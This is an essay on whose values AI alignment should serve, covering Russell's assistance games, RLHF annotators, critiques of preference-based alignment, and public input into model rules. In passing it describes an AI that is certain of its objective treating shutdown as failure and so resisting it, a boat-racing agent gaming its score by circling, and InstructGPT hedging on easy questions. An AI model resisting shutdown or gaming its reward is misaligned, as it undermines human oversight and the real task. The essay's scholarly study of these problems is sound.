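# Whose values count when AI learns human preferences

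## What it means to align an AI system with human values

Value alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with human values, however one defines them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical task, getting values or principles into a machine so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative one, deciding which values or principles to put there. An engineer with a good set of values may fail at the technical task, or may succeed at it but build a machine that reliably follows values most of its users reject. Gabriel doubts that the two tasks can be fully separated, with the machinery built first and the values added afterwards, because a method can suit some moral theories better than others. A method that maximises a score fits utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness, more easily than it fits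 theories that forbid certain acts whatever the gain.

Beyond that broad sense, the field has no settled definition. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They propose treating alignment as a continuing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Empty Signifier Problem* that hardly anybody objects to "alignment with human values" as long as nobody spells it out. But once a developer has to write instructions, hire people and collect data, someone must decide which values the phrase refers to, and in practice that means deciding whose values count.

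### Wiener's warning

The worry is much older than the present methods. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and so must always remain under their control. His counter-example was a checkers program that recorded past games, worked out which features of a position had gone with winning, and changed the weight it gave them. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had written it.

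Norbert Wiener worried that automatic machines work faster than people can follow, so an owner may learn what has gone wrong only when it is too late to intervene. He also worried that they carry out their instructions literally. A bottle factory run for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points but lose the country, if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants. Wiener also retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery at work kills his son. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure of having given it "the purpose which we really desire" and not a "colorful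 imitation of it".

In most of these examples, the person who had the wish can see at once that something has gone wrong. The manufacturer does not want the bottles, and the father does not want the money. Wiener's "we" causes no trouble in these cases, but it does when people disagree about whether a result is a failure.

### Russell's programme

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has built a research programme on much the same warning. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual way of making AI the "standard model", in which people define a fixed objective and the machine finds the best means to it. He thinks this is a mistake anywhere outside the laboratory, because nobody can write down completely and correctly what people want, and a capable machine will protect whatever objective it has against interference. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*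 gives social media as a current example. An algorithm that chooses posts to maximise clicks can raise its score by making users more predictable rather than by showing them what they like.

Russell's remedy is to leave the objective open, following three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. It ultimately learns about them from human behaviour, which Russell defines broadly to include requests, commands, inaction and even social structures.

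The assistance game expresses this idea mathematically. In the simplest version, one human and one robot play for the same payoff, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises those probabilities as the two of them act. The human may behave differently because the robot is watching, for instance by trying to teach it. If the robot is certain of its objective, being switched off is simply a way of failing. But if it is uncertain, it can treat the human reaching for the off switch as evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome, so it has no incentive to resist. Uncertainty thus serves the purpose Wiener intended for human oversight, at least as long as the robot interprets the human correctly.

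Russell acknowledges that the simplest version leaves out people's irrational behavior, their changing preferences, and the fact that a machine's actions usually affect more than one person. He counts how to weigh those people against each other among the open questions.

### A job abroad and a grandmother

That last difficulty arises in ordinary requests. For example, a user might ask an assistant, "My mother wants me to refuse a job abroad and care for my grandmother. What should I do?"

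Reply A starts from the user's own plans. It considers what the job would mean for the user's future and suggests ways to help from a distance. It also says that the mother is entitled to her wish, but the decision is the user's. Reply B starts from the duties of a family member. It considers what the grandmother needs, who else could provide it, what the user owes to both women, and whether the job could wait. Both are courteous and well informed, and neither gives an order. Some readers will find A cold, and others will find B too demanding.

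A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another. The person may state it, or an observer may infer it from a choice. The user who boards the plane, for example, is usually taken to prefer the job. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, such as 7 for taking the job and 4 for staying. Assigning these numbers requires some order in the person's preferences. Russell traces this requirement to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Their conditions for rational choice include transitivity, which means that someone who prefers the job to staying, and staying to finding the grandmother a nursing home, must also prefer the job to the nursing home. If a person meets all the conditions, one can describe that person as maximising expected utility, which is the average utility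 of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A *language model* is a very large neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a text. AI assistants are language models with further training, much of which depends on *annotators*, the people whom a developer pays or recruits to compare or rate a system's outputs. An annotator might see two replies side by side and mark the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score any reply, and then trains the assistant to produce replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The user with the grandmother has no part in it, because the scores are based on the judgments of people who rated other conversations, possibly in another country.

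RLHF, like Russell's plan, is based on human preferences, but it drops most of the plan's uncertainty about them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that rewarding highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking what the user wants, and proposes assistance games as a replacement. It tests them in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player put up a building without knowing the player's plan beforehand. Family advice is very different from that test, but in the grandmother case, too, an assistant on Russell's plan would have reason to ask a question or two before favouring either reply.

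Both approaches treat preferences as what the AI should learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this outlook *preferentism*, the view that preferences adequately represent people's values and that alignment means satisfying those preferences. They describe it as the dominant practice and reject it.

### The builder's five decisions

Somebody who wants to turn a language model into an assistant that can answer the user has five decisions to make, in this order:

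1. What should the system learn?
2. Whom should the builder ask?
3. How should the builder infer values from what those people say and do?
4. How should the builder combine the answers when people disagree?
5. How should the builder check the finished system?

Each of them can change which reply the user gets.

The system might learn to do what the user asks, what the user would want on reflection, what is good for the user, or what some moral standard requires. If it learns to satisfy the user's wishes, it will lean towards reply A, though less firmly than one might expect, because many people want above all to do right by their grandmothers. If it learns a standard of conduct from a community in which the young look after the old, it will lean towards B. The builder also has to name the *principal*, the person or group the system acts for. If the user is the only principal, the system treats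 the mother's wish as a fact about the user's situation, but if the family is the principal, that wish is among those it should serve. A person's wishes can also change. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, and someone who takes the job at twenty-five may see that choice differently after their grandmother dies.

Answers on this subject depend greatly on who is asked. The World Values Survey asked people about a statement that *Family policy from a global perspective* quotes as "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". In China in 2018, 98 per cent of 3,036 respondents agreed, according to the survey's *It is children duty to take care of ill parent (Q38)* (2023). The survey found 83 per cent agreement in the Philippines in 2019, but only 12 per cent in the Netherlands in 2022, where 54 per cent disagreed.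 People within one country can also be divided, as in Germany in 2017 and 2018, where 48 per cent agreed and 36 per cent disagreed. These figures are unweighted, and the statement mentions neither grandparents nor jobs, so they don't show how many people would choose reply B. But a builder who recruited annotators only in China would have little reason to expect the same reward model as one who recruited only in the Netherlands.

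Inferring people's values from their choices is harder than it looks. An annotator who marks A as the better reply could have any of several reasons for the same click. She may believe that grown children owe nobody such a sacrifice. She may just prefer A's clearer prose, or find B presumptuous coming from a machine, even though she would say the same thing to her own son. Russell gives an example from chess, where an observer who assumed that the players were perfectly rational would conclude from a losing move that the loser wanted to lose. Developers therefore need an assumption, usually expressed as a formula, about how preferences lead to choices, and they will infer different values from the same clicks if they make different assumptions.

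The next step is *aggregation*, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking or objective. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B, a single reward model trained on all 100 will score A higher. An assistant trained to earn high scores will then tend to give A to everyone, including users like the 40 who preferred B. The result would be different with the same annotators if the builder trained a separate reward model for each group, or had the assistant find out more about the user first.

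Checking raises the earlier questions again, because the checker also needs a standard. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to three leading assistants of early 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One dilemma resembles the grandmother case. An eldest child has an opportunity abroad, but the parents are ageing, the younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the community considers it a duty to stay. Over all ten dilemmas, the assistants' advice averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for personal autonomy, which suggests that something like reply A is the default. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the scores came from another language model whose instructions did not define autonomy, and no readers from the ten countries in the study checked them. A reply can also leave the decision to the user and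 still dwell on duty, so a high autonomy score does not by itself show whether the reply is closer to A or B. A checker who looks for respect for the user's independence will pass A, while one who asks whether anybody is looking after the grandmother may well prefer B.

One side in the dispute over this work sees learning from preferences as a neutral way to serve everybody, because it accepts people's wants as they are. The other side thinks the method assumes a particular view of people, as separate choosers whose wants a machine can score and add together.

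## Deciding what the system should learn: preferences or something else

Before collecting judgments, a builder has to decide what they are meant to be evidence of. Gabriel lists six things a system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. For most requests, the choice makes no difference. Someone who wants a train timetable has asked for it, means to get it and is better off with it. But for the user with the job offer and the grandmother, the six targets can call for different responses.

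### Six possible targets

A system that follows *instructions* does literally what the user asks. The user asked what to do, so either "Take the job" or "Stay" would be a complete answer. Gabriel illustrates the danger of taking instructions literally with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score. The agent scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race.

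A system that follows *intentions* works out what the user meant. Few people in this position want only a verdict, and the user may want help thinking the decision through, or a kind way to tell the mother about one already made. Gabriel notes that understanding an intention may require understanding the culture and institutions behind the words. "Care for my grandmother" could mean visiting every Sunday in one family and moving into her flat in another. Even a system that understood the user perfectly might do harm, because people can intend something unwise or wrong, such as telling the mother that the contract is already signed.

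*Revealed preferences* are the preferences an observer infers from a person's behaviour. If the user has applied for five jobs abroad and visits the grandmother twice a year, that behaviour suggests a preference for the job. Economists have studied this approach at length, and it relies on data that a system can get. But people reveal preferences only in situations they have faced, and the user has probably never had to choose between a career and a relative's last years. Gabriel also has moral objections. People sometimes want things that harm them, and they may have learned to want little because they never had much. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and a system that counted these automatically could restrict other people's freedom. The mother's wish is a preference about someone else's life. Readers who favour reply B may feel that this description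 misses the point, because a mother has a claim on her child that a meddling stranger does not.

*Informed preferences* are what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. To find them, the assistant would ask how long the grandmother is likely to need care and whether the employer would hold the post. This removes many mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want something cruel or self-destructive, a point Gabriel takes from David Hume. Some philosophers therefore argue that goals themselves can be irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which goals are rational, so a builder has no agreed list to adopt.

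*Interests* are what is objectively good for a person, such as health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about these than about what is rational. Agreeing on the list still does not settle the grandmother case, because taking the job serves some of these interests and staying serves others. The list also covers only what is good for the user. Gabriel observes that stealing may be in a person's interest even if they are not entitled to steal, and the user might likewise benefit from leaving even if nobody else can care for the sick grandmother.

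*Values*, in Gabriel's sense, concern what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He favours this target, expressed as principles, because principles can combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to do as they wish unless they would harm somebody else. This principle supports reply A, if leaving the grandmother to others does not count as harm. Gabriel also mentions an ethic of mutual recognition that puts human relationships first, which would support something closer to B. A builder who aims at values therefore has to choose among them, and Gabriel sees deciding who has the right to choose as a major difficulty.

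### Russell's case for preferences

Russell thinks that learning preferences makes it unnecessary to choose whose values to put into machines. He argues this in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that Nathan Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. Critics keep asking Russell whose values he will use, and what gives well-off Western scientists the right to decide. He replies that he does not want to put any values into machines.

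Russell traces the misunderstanding to two meanings of "value". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, and measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell means the technical sense, and recommends the word "preferences" to avoid confusion. He thinks installing values in a machine would be a mistake, because they are so hard to get exactly right and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. The machine should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. In principle, it could keep billions of separate models, one for each person on Earth. Russell doesn't think this is too much to ask, given that Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles.

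This is a serious answer to the charge of imposing a moral code. Under Russell's plan, nobody has to decide for everyone whether grown children owe their elders care. The system will model a user in Manila who believes they do differently from a user in Rotterdam who doesn't, and it can ask when it is unsure which kind of user it has. Russell also plays down moral dilemmas, writing that machines could resolve most of them wrongly without a catastrophic effect on humanity. That may well be true, but it is little help to this user, who has come with a moral dilemma.

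Gardels had argued that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples. Russell answered that nobody he knew in alignment believed in installing one universal set of values, and that when preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, whether an AI system or the United Nations. But he also said that, by and large, if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life prevails "every time". Most people would agree, but it is unclear whether a machine could learn such a rule from preferences alone. Weighing the believer's wish against the victim's might favour the victim in almost every case, but a right that always prevails does not depend on the result of the weighing. Russell could say that he is only reporting what nearly everybody prefers, in which case the rule would change if enough people changed their minds. Otherwise, the rule is a value in the everyday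 sense, and someone has to build it into the system.

### Staying out of duty

The economist Amartya Sen had doubted long before whether an observer could learn so much about a person from one ranking. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished two ways of caring about others. If hearing about torture makes someone feel ill, that is *sympathy*, because other people's suffering lowers that person's own welfare. If someone feels no worse but thinks the torture is wrong and is prepared to act against it, that is *commitment*.

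Suppose two users turn down the job. One would worry too much about her grandmother to enjoy life abroad. The other would be happy there within a month, but stays because he thinks it would be wrong to go. A system that learns from choices will give staying the higher utility in both cases. If it infers that both users are better off at home, it is wrong about the second. He is acting from what Sen called commitment, which "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Much of economic theory had treated the two as identical.

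Asking the two users later how satisfied they are might not tell them apart either. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that commitment depends on the reason for a choice, whatever the person expects to feel. The man who stayed out of duty may end up enjoying his grandmother's company, but he still acted from commitment because enjoyment was not why he stayed.

The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen makes a wider complaint, that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral judgment and actual behaviour. Sen wrote that somebody who never needed to distinguish these "must be a bit of a fool", and suggested that people also rank their rankings. Another post, *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), gives the example of a person who wishes they liked vegetarian food more, and who may order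 it for that reason while still preferring the lamb. The user may similarly want the job and wish they wanted it less. Sen left open how much commitment matters in practice, and expected this to vary from field to field. But he was clear that finding out would take introspection and discussion as well as watching people choose. For a builder, this means asking annotators and users for both their choices and their reasons.

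A defender of preferences can say that the man does prefer to stay, all things considered, and that an assistant should respect this. That is a reasonable use of "prefer", but it means only that he judged staying to be best. Satisfying a preference in this sense doesn't show that the assistant has made him better off, so anyone who wants to satisfy preferences because doing so benefits people needs another argument.

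### Preferences that fit the circumstances

People's wants can also shrink to match what they expect to get. In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Jon Elster (2016) discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the criterion of justice if those wants come from a process that has already settled what people can have. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants will see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because the fox does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get any, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

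The preface to the reissue of *Sour Grapes* sets out two problems for the theory that it is right to satisfy people's desires. The first is that if desires adapt without limit, the theory gives no guidance, because people will end up satisfied whatever anyone does. The second is that satisfying adapted desires does not seem intuitively to be the right aim.

Elster's fox unknowingly adapts his preferences to escape the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats this as one form of adaptation among others. Sen was concerned with deprivation. He observes, in a passage that Gabriel quotes, that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may put up with deprivation more easily than those who grew up with more.

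Suppose a user is a young woman whose family has always expected daughters to stay at home, and she tells the assistant she never much wanted to work abroad. She may be right about herself, or she may, like the fox, have unconsciously adapted her desires to her circumstances. Readers who favour A will probably suspect the latter. They may be slower to suspect a man from a town where everybody leaves at eighteen who says he has never much needed his family, although he could have adapted in the same way. Giving up a desire is not always a mistake, either. The preface says "the fox is no Buddhist" because an unconscious drive changed the fox's desires, whereas a person may also let go of a desire after seeing clearly what it is worth. To tell these cases apart, a builder needs a view of which ways of changing one's mind are good, and a record of what people now prefer does not supply one.

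The assistant may itself be part of the circumstances. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences while dealing with AI systems, so satisfying those preferences does not show that a system has respected them, because it may have changed what they want. An assistant that a user consults every evening for a month might leave them content to go or content to stay, and it would earn a high satisfaction score either way.

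### What lies behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on objections like these in their case against preferentism, which they divide into four theses:

- People act, at least approximately, so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
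- To align a system with one person, developers should make it maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- To align a system with many people, they should make it maximise the satisfaction of those people's combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present these as a cluster of views and think that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Their main objection is that the theses treat preferences as basic, when people construct preferences out of reasons. A bare ranking of two options doesn't show whether someone tends to choose one of them, likes it, or has made a considered judgment in its favour. People often reason with *thick concepts*, such as courage, cruelty or neglect, which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who says that leaving would be neglect is claiming that the grandmother needs help she will not get, and is also condemning the departure.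 A system that records only a utility of 4 for the job and 7 for staying captures none of this reasoning.

The loss matters when circumstances change. Suppose two users both rank staying first, one because leaving would be neglect and the other because the mother would be furious. If an aunt then offers to move in with the grandmother, the first user may be free to go, but the second may feel as stuck as before. A system that has learned only their rankings cannot predict this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a builder who doesn't know people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways those people would endorse.

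Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept separately, so a job might do well on ambition and badly on loyalty. The person then weighs these results against one another as far as the situation allows, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. Gaps can arise because some values are *incommensurable*, meaning people cannot rank them or trade them off on one common scale. For example, someone might have to either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. A utility function cannot express this, because it gives each option a number, and if two numbers are not equal, one of them is higher.

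The criticism applies to some uses of preferences more than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily weigh quality against cost when they buy groceries, and that a single score can work well for such choices. They also point out that RLHF annotators usually aren't reporting what they would enjoy, because developers ask them which reply is more helpful, truthful or harmless. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard of conduct, though developers call them preferences. On this reading, part of the problem with current practice is how developers describe it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to aim openly at norms suited to an assistant's role.

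### Correcting preferences for error

Defenders of preferences usually reply that a builder can correct them first. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways of doing so. Behavioural economists separate the preferences people act on from those that should count. Welfare economists leave out choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. Other researchers "launder" preferences to remove biases or, like Sen, look at people's preferences about their own preferences.

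*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a simple correction for preferences that break transitivity, as when a user ranks the job above staying and staying above the nursing home, but the nursing home above the job. After each answer, the system fills in the comparisons that follow from the answers so far, instead of asking the user about every pair. In this example, it would record a preference for the job over the nursing home.

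Edelman and colleagues reply that every such correction brings in a value from outside. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions are ancillary, and the preferences themselves don't determine either. They point out that choosing a career over relationships looks the same whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. Even before making any corrections, a builder has to choose which comparisons to ask about, because there are infinitely many and only a few can be asked. To find out whether someone values integrity, the builder must already understand integrity well enough to ask about telling the truth when it would be unkind.

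How damaging this is depends on the correction. If the user believes the grandmother has years to live when she has weeks, nearly everyone, including the user, would want the assistant to correct the mistake. *A Statistical Case* openly favours adding standards from outside. It proposes that people agree on rules before a system goes into use, and claims that rules of rational preference with broad support are easy to find. That may be true of transitivity, but it is much less likely for a rule about when a mother's influence becomes undue pressure. An economist who treats her pleading as an ancillary condition, like addiction, will disregard it and may well conclude that the user really wants the job. One who thinks people learn from their families what they owe to others will take it into account.

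The critics of preferentism also have to bring in values. Edelman and colleagues want structured models of value that separate love and responsibility from fads and addictions, and they rely on what most people would recognise as legitimate. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further, proposing a floor of properties that no system may violate, with room for different values above it. It acknowledges that the floor would rule out a vast array of preferences people actually have. A builder who adopts such a floor at least knows they have made a choice, which is easy to miss if they think they are simply learning what people want.

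### What alignment papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers explain what they mean by value. They started from four papers that influenced the development of training on human feedback, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as preferences or as principles. Each question had two possible answers, plus a third for unclear cases.

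| Finding | Share of the 94 papers | How often coders agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Names no specific group of humans whose values the system should follow | 91% | 80.1% |
| Describes values in a thin way, without their social setting | 66% | 52.8% |

The choice of starting papers helps to explain the second finding. Researchers who cite work on learning from human feedback are likely to use preferences themselves, and the sample may have missed people who approach alignment in other ways. Smart and colleagues similarly call it unsurprising that 87 per cent of the papers use utility maximisation, because it is an inherent part of RLHF. The sample also ends in 2024, the year Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published their critique, so it cannot show whether researchers have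 since changed their approach.

Some of the coding is also unreliable. The coders did little better than the 50 per cent agreement expected by chance when judging whether a paper's account of values is thin or thick, and they agreed 54.0 per cent of the time on whether a paper treats value as one thing (monism) or several (pluralism). Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70. Even on whether a paper defines value, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. Kappa can be low when most papers get the same answer, so this does not overturn the 79 per cent figure, but it is a reason to treat that figure as rough.

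The lack of definitions is harder to blame on the sampling, since nothing about RLHF prevents a researcher from defining values, and the team had already removed papers that used the term casually. But Smart and colleagues go beyond their data when they infer that anyone who adopts this framework must believe values are individual, static and reducible to one measure. An engineer can use preferences as a convenient measurement while believing that values involve more than preferences. For example, one of the four starting papers, OpenAI's 2022 report on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, states that the training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly the company's own labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general. Most of the papers in the audit do not include even this much explanation.

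## Deciding whose judgments are collected and who writes the rules

People shape an assistant's values through at least three jobs. Annotators compare replies. Someone else writes the instructions that annotators, or an AI model standing in for them, use to judge which reply is better. Someone also approves the document that sets out how the finished assistant should behave. A developer can open one of these jobs to the public and keep the other two, so a large number of participants is weak evidence of public influence by itself. A thousand annotators in Manila would have little effect on the grandmother case if they were instructed to reward whichever reply best protected the user's independence.

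### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is old but unusually well documented. To train it, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that 53 per cent of them were in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had a university education. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey were more likely than the InstructGPT group to be White and American.

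The contractors had limited freedom. OpenAI chose them partly for how closely their labels matched those of its own researchers, who also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers told contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The instructions also favoured replies that admitted uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on easy questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

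OpenAI also checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of 40 people. It split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for contractors whose choices were in the training data. Other contractors, who had not taken the screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. These results suggest that individual quirks were not a major problem, but they are much weaker evidence about cultural differences, because the five groups came from one screened pool and the unscreened contractors came from the same two suppliers. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so the data did not record most disagreements.

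OpenAI's customers had some influence too, because they wrote many of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, but they did disclose who the people were. By contrast, *Decoding Alignment* found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and later work.

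### Wider samples

Researchers have since collected judgments from many more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models, along with their ratings of the replies. Participants chose their own topics and received no guidelines on what a good reply was, so they made some of the decisions that OpenAI's researchers had kept for themselves. They disagreed about how important it was for an assistant to reflect their values, rating it 54 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with answers spread widely on both sides.

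The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places when only participants from Asia were counted, and another rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with values. For example, people disliked refusals and liked longer replies, although such features explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the whole population tended to be less satisfied than when a representative panel of the same size did. A panel of 100 White Americans made choices that pleased the whole population more on average than the representative panel's choices, but pleased non-White participants less. A builder who looked only at the average would miss that difference. Even the most popular model in the American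 sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's first choice among the models shown.

Annotators with varied views can also fail to express them if the replies they choose from are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If the model writes four secular replies, the annotators' choices cannot reveal that difference. Similarly, an annotator who thinks the user should stay with the grandmother could not express that view by choosing between four versions of reply A.

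Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression. Opinion varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they leaned almost entirely towards secular reasoning and self-expression, a position that matched only 41 per cent of the participants' scores. That figure is approximate because another AI model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 80 to 91 per cent of test cases. The figure also depends on the everyday prompts the researchers selected.

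The researchers addressed this by asking a model to write four replies representing diverse values. On average, these sets included a traditional reply 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for sets of four ordinary replies. Four standard methods barely moved a model towards any of the values tested when they used ordinary replies to PRISM's prompts. With the more varied replies, the methods that retrained the model produced answers closer to the chosen value around 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

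Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and in 44 per cent the annotators explained their choice, so the dataset partly records reasons as well as rankings. *PALMs* (2026) later used the data to train a separate model for each country, with the number of pairs of replies ranging from 92,348 for France to 192,696 for India. It first translated everything into English so that differences in language would not affect the comparison between countries. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a Hindi speaker's word for what a grandchild owes may lose much of its meaning in translation. Because people within each country disagree so much, a national model would still suit many of its citizens badly.

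The largest of these samples is also the narrowest geographically. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports on 23,404 people in Britain and the United States who evaluated 28 models. It divides participants by age, ethnicity and political party, so it can show whether Reform UK voters and Greens like the same assistant.

| Collection | People | Countries | Recruited through | Hourly pay |
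|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 | 75, by birth | Prolific, an online research platform | £9 |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | A data-labelling platform | $28–90 |
| HUMAINE (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) | 23,404 | Britain, United States | Prolific | £9 |

### What annotators are paid, and what replaces them

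These are rates for published research, and commercial work can pay far less. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. They were helping to build a filter for harmful text rather than comparing an assistant's replies, but their work still shaped what users would see.

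Low pay is unfair to the workers. It may also affect the data, because someone who needs the next contract has a reason to guess what the client wants to hear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors' preferences were influenced by, among other things, being paid and who had given them the instructions. Better pay would not give annotators any say over those instructions. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin", since the people whose feedback makes a system work usually get no share of the profits.

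Developers are replacing some annotators with AI models. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe one method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own replies against written principles and the results serve as training data. Smart and colleagues audited 94 alignment papers and found a trend they call "alignment without humans", in which researchers justify replacing annotators by describing people as expensive, slow or unreliable judges of their own preferences. Some papers use simulated people instead. Few of the papers specify whose values the system should follow, and only 29 give the number of human raters, which is usually below 100.

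An AI rater can apply the same rule to a million replies, and anyone can read the rule if the developer publishes it. But using an AI rater shifts influence from the people who compare replies to whoever writes the principles. Earlier annotators keep some influence, because the rater usually learned to judge replies partly from their choices. That training can affect which reply it picks when the principle is to choose the "more caring" one.

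### Asking the public about the rules

One option is to let the public help write the principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about 1,000 people, all Americans, to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the most widely supported principles. This model showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

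OpenAI's larger effort concerned its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) later reported the results of a survey of about the same size. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Without reading the Spec, they ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

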